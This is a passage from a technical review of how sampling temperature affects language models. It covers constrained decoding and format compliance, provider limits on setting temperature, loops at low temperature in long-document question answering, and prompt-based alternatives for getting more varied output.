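Neither of these studies shows what constrained decoding does at high temperature. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) compares T = 0 with T = 1 for diffusion models, which fill in an output's tokens over several passes and not strictly from left to right. Without constraints, Dream-7B's JSON accuracy fell from 63.9% at T = 0 to 22.3% at T = 1, mainly because fewer outputs met the required format. With constraints, accuracy at T = 1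 stayed close to its T = 0 level. This suggests that most of the loss came from format errors, but the study does not go above T = 1, and other language models usually keep their format at that temperature.

Robinson's runs at T = 1.5 may have tested constrained decoding above T = 1. Robinson lists the grammar among the settings held constant across temperatures, but does not say outright that the software enforced one. The results are consistent with enforcement, since all 36,960 requests to Llama in the experiment produced valid answers, while a few had failed at T = 1 in the original unconstrained runs.

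If a grammar was in force, it did not prevent failures in Qwen's ten-person requests. Of the 291 that failed on the European survey, 110 hit the token limit. The other 181 would mostly have had numbers outside the permitted range, since the grammar would have fixed the structure. On the health survey, only four of 83 failures hit the limit. High temperature would then have caused both endless outputs and out-of-range values, the two kinds of failure that a grammar for structure still allows.

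A clearer test would run one model with and without a mask at several temperatures up to 2.0, on a task with a one-letter answer and a task with a long text field. The mask should keep the one-letter answers valid at every temperature. On the long-text task, masked outputs should start running to the token limit at about the temperature where unconstrained text becomes incoherent.

### Whether enforced format counts as compliance

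If we judge compliance by the output, a system with a mask complies, because the user asked for a letter and received one. Anyone who counts Gemma's noise at T = 2.0 as a compliance failure is using the same standard, so they should also count the masked system's answer as compliant.

The result still doesn't show whether the model follows instructions. Under the mask, a model with random weights would also return "A" or "B" every time, even if the prompt asked for a poem. Format compliance under constrained decoding therefore measures the software, and only unconstrained outputs can show whether the model keeps the format itself. A mask could also hide the changes in format that La Rosa uses to find fragile models without an answer key.

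The total probability m of the permitted tokens before masking is a more precise measure. In the example with "Well", the model gives 98.4% of its probability to the two letters at T = 1, so it would nearly always have complied without the mask. If m were 1%, almost all of the compliance would come from the mask. *Repair, Not Improvement* records 1 − m, the probability that the mask removes. Sun and Zhang's "model belief" loses m in the rescaling, so it shows which answer the model prefers but not how likely the model was to give a permitted answer at all.

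A low m can also mean that there was a reason not to answer. Gemma's reply that it could not flip a coin broke the format but was true. A mask that permitted only H and T would have replaced that reply with a sequence of flips, and the user would not have known that the model's most likely response was to decline.

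## Whether the failure matters at the temperatures people use

Most of the collapses described so far happened at temperatures of 1.3 or higher. Common defaults are between 0.6 and 1.0, where most models keep their format. Nine of La Rosa's thirteen models lost less than four points on MMLU-Pro between T = 0.7 and T = 1.0, although the other four lost 7 to 11. Users who keep the default will therefore seldom see complete gibberish, and on some models they can no longer change the temperature.

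### Models with a fixed temperature

In 2025, Anthropic's documentation listed a default temperature of 1.0 for its Claude models and a permitted range of 0.0 to 1.0. Users who sent requests directly to the company therefore could not set the temperature to 1.3, where Llama-3.1-8B collapsed.

With Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, Anthropic removed the option to change the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default returns a 400 error (invalid request) instead of a reply from the model. According to the notes, the same rule applies to Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and these settings can also cause the error on Haiku 5.5, released in October.

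The rule very probably also covers Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5.2. LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many companies' models, lists the same error for Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's own software kit describes top-p and top-k as unsupported on models released after Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 still seems to accept other temperatures, because a note from November says its text may lack Anthropic's watermark when a request sets a different temperature.

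The same request can have a different outcome when it is sent through another company. OpenRouter (2026) accepts a temperature for Opus 4.7 but silently ignores it, so the request succeeds. A researcher who tested the model this way at T = 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 would get about the same accuracy each time and might conclude that it tolerates high temperature unusually well, as may have happened with Mixtral in Beacon. One way to check is to request a random number a few hundred times at two temperatures. If the setting works, the answers should be more evenly spread at the higher temperature.

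A fixed temperature also prevents researchers from using low values to make results repeatable. This loss is smaller than it seems, because low values don't guarantee repeatability. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, Claude's output would not be fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.0, and Sun and Zhang found that GPT-4o's probabilities varied between identical requests at T = 0.

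### Reasons to raise the temperature

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can still choose any temperature, and some people have reasons to choose a high one. Robinson used T = 1.5 for simulated survey answers, and Peeperkorn and colleagues tested temperatures up to 2.0 to see whether stories became more original. Wang and colleagues treat sampling at 1.3 as an established way to get more varied answers.

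Reinforcement learning also needs variety. The model attempts the same problem several times, and training makes the better attempts more likely. If the attempts are all alike, none is better than the rest, so the model learns nothing from them. For this reason, An and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in *POLARIS* at temperatures of up to 1.5, just below the point where its output became noisy. That temperature may be too high for other models. Llama-3.1-8B solved only 9% of La Rosa's grade-school problems at 1.5, so if it were trained at that temperature, it would learn mostly from noise.

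In a market-research example from their work on "model belief", Sun and Zhang had GPT-4o play a shopper who could choose Pampers diapers, Huggies diapers or neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents each, while the price of Pampers ran from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps. They collected 1,000 replies at each price, and the share that chose Pampers gives a demand curve. The main runs used T = 1, but Sun and Zhang also varied the temperature at a Pampers price of 31 cents. Above T = 1.8, GPT-4o began to give erratic and nonsensical replies.

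La Rosa's small models broke down at much lower temperatures when they had to write out their reasoning. Length may explain part of the difference, because GPT-4o named its choice after only about six tokens on average in the main runs.

Temperature distorted the results well before the replies broke down. Below T = 1, GPT-4o chose the leading brand too often, and above it the brands' shares moved closer together. Suppose a model names Pampers 90% of the time at T = 1 and Huggies the other 10%. If the choice is a single draw between two tokens, Pampers' share becomes 99% at T = 0.5, 81% at T = 1.5 and 77% at T = 1.8. The estimated market share at 1.8 is off by 13 points, even though every reply is valid and passes a format check.

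The extra variety also doesn't reflect how real customers differ, because a higher temperature makes the probabilities of the possible answers more even, whatever the true split is. High temperature can therefore harm simulated surveys even if the model never loses its format.

### Loops at low temperature

La Rosa's results support lowering the temperature from 1.3 to 0.7 to preserve the format, but a different failure appears near zero. Anthropic's 2025 documentation recommended values close to 0.0 for analytical and multiple-choice questions.

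In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) had 35 open-weight models answer questions about sets of computer-generated documents totaling about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens. All 35 models ran at the shortest length, 26 at the middle one and 11 at the longest, with eight runs at each of four temperatures. Roig counted a response as a loss of coherence if it ran to the output limit, and attributed these failures to endless loops.

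Ten models showed a marked effect. In the eight models below, the share of such responses fell at every step from T = 0 to T = 1.0. In the other two, the share never reached 2%.

| Model | Length of documents | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32,000 | 3.23% | 1.65% | 1.18% | 0.20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 128,000 | 5.07% | 4.02% | 2.21% | 0.33% |
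| MiniMax M2.1 | 128,000 | 2.96% | 1.22% | 0.42% | 0.37% |
| Qwen3 4B | 200,000 | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 200,000 | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6 | 200,000 | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

At 32,000 tokens, most models had almost no such failures at any temperature. With longer documents, stronger models began to fail this way too. At T = 0, GLM 4.7's failure rate rose from zero at 32,000 tokens to 0.29% at 128,000 and 2.59% at 200,000. Roig calculates that a rate of 0.29% would mean about 640 failed queries a month for an organisation with 1,000 users who each ask ten questions a day.

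Greedy decoding cannot leave a loop once the repeated phrase has become the most probable continuation, but sampling can, and is more likely to at higher temperatures. Suppose that at T = 1 a looping model always gives the next token of the phrase a probability of 99%, and the remaining 1% belongs to a single token that would end the loop. After 1,000 more tokens, the chance that the model is still looping is 100% at T = 0, 99% at T = 0.4, 24% at T = 0.7 and 0.004% at T = 1. Real loops may be harder to leave, because each repetition makes the next one more likely, as Holtzman and colleagues found with GPT-2.

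Loops and high-temperature noise can both fill an output to its length limit and leave the checking program without an answer, but they need opposite remedies. A truncation sampler prevents noise but cannot break a loop, because the loop consists of highly probable tokens. Roig suggests testing a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. Compressing the text can distinguish the two failures, because a loop shrinks to almost nothing while noise hardly shrinks.

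As temperature rises, loops become rarer and noise more common, so the share of generations that hit the token limit should fall at first and then rise. The results for Llama 3.1 8B fit this pattern. On Roig's 128,000-token documents, the share fell from 14% at T = 0 to 2% at T = 1.0, while on La Rosa's MMLU-Pro questions it rose from 11% at T = 0.7 to 86% at T = 1.3. However, the two studies used different tasks and token limits, and neither covered the whole temperature range.

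Some responses that reach the limit are coherent answers that ran out of room, rather than loops. In La Rosa's sample, this was true of nearly all the responses that reached the limit at T = 0.7. It may also be true of some of the failures Roig reports, especially those of Qwen3 4B, which still reached the limit on 8.4% of responses at T = 1.0.

Roig's accuracy data favour a temperature of zero more than Roig's conclusions do. T = 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. For fabrication, the invention of facts that are not in the documents, T = 0 was best in 42 combinations and one of three higher temperatures was best in the other 48. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. But if temperature made no difference, each of the four temperatures would come first in about 22 combinations,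 so 42 favours T = 0. The differences are small. At 32,000 tokens, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about two points.

A low temperature does little harm with short prompts, but with long ones it can leave some prompts unanswered. Roig recommends 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise, although Llama 3.1 8B still failed on 6.3% of its 128,000-token responses at 0.7. Long prompts also make high temperatures riskier because, as Roush and colleagues found, models become less certain of the right token. The range of safe temperatures therefore seems to narrow from both ends as prompts get longer.

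### Other ways to get variety

Changing the prompt can produce more variety than raising the temperature. Wang and colleagues compared several methods by collecting three replies to each question. In one task, the model read a statement that divides people, such as "It's wrong to keep your health a secret", and picked one of four answers. Two answers agreed with the statement and two disagreed, each for a different reason. The variety score is 0 if the three replies always give the same reason and 1 if they always give three different ones.

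| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three wordings in English | 0.079 | 0.089 | 0.050 | 0.094 |
| The same at T = 1.3 | 0.161 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.236 |
| Random personas | 0.166 | 0.128 | 0.135 | 0.143 |
| Three languages | 0.249 | 0.299 | 0.262 | 0.555 |
| Three languages with personal details | 0.300 | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.471 |

The personas were characters such as a nightclub security guard. For the multilingual method, the researchers wrote the prompt in English, Chinese and Japanese, and each version described the model as an assistant who spoke that language. The more detailed version also gave the assistant a name, a birthplace and a favourite food.

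When two replies match and one differs, the score for that statement is 0.58. GPT-4o's replies therefore varied on at most 14% of the statements with plain English prompts, 28% at T = 1.3 and 52% with the detailed multilingual prompts. A high score is not always good, because picking letters at random would score about 0.70. The 0.555 for Llama 3.1 8B could therefore partly reflect trouble with Chinese and Japanese.

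Wang and colleagues asked the model to name ten people in a profession and scored how varied the names were in nationality, ethnicity and region. They also tried two simpler methods: adding a request for diversity, and showing the model its earlier names before asking for more.

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three wordings in English | 0.315 | 0.314 | 0.311 | 0.325 | none |
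| The same at T = 1.3 | 0.344 | 0.345 | 0.357 | not reported | lists in the wrong format |
| Request for diversity | 0.370 | 0.349 | 0.341 | 0.322 | one extra sentence |
| Earlier names shown | 0.378 | 0.363 | 0.359 | 0.377 | longer prompts, sent one after another |
| Three languages | 0.415 | 0.426 | 0.402 | 0.427 | translation in both directions |

Adding a single sentence did better than T = 1.3 for both GPT models and worse for Llama 3.3 70B. Showing the earlier names did better than high temperature in all three models that allow a comparison, though only barely in Llama. The multilingual method did best, but the test favours it because a prompt about China or Japan brings up Chinese or Japanese names, which raise the score. The method may help less when someone wants ten different plots for a story.

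Multilingual prompts can also lower accuracy. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did about 5% worse with them, while GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. Some of the names were also made up. Human checkers confirmed 92 of 105 Chinese names when the prompt was translated into Chinese, but only 77 of 105 when it stayed in English and described the assistant as Chinese-speaking, which takes less work.

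For a question with a few fixed answers, reading the model's probabilities can replace most of the sampling. In the diaper study, Sun and Zhang wanted to estimate price sensitivity to within 10% of the value from the full set of replies, with 95% confidence. This took 93 replies at each price when they counted the model's choices, and five when they used its probabilities. An estimate within 5% took 383 replies by counting and 16 with probabilities. With the newer GPT-5.2, using probabilities cut the number of replies by a factor of about six.

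This method works only if the provider returns token probabilities, and it is harder to apply to models that reason at length before they answer. Two shortcuts failed to reproduce the original demand curve. When Sun and Zhang required a one-word answer, demand fell more sharply than in the original as the price rose. When they asked GPT-4o to state its probabilities as percentages, it gave Pampers a probability of 42% to 49% at every price, so the demand curve was almost flat.

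Methods that change the model or its usual input also have drawbacks. Baldelli and colleagues found that fine-tuning for variety made some of their models worse at arithmetic, and Yun and colleagues found that removing the chat template weakened instruction following. For a task with a required format, removing the template could invalidate as many answers as a high temperature would.
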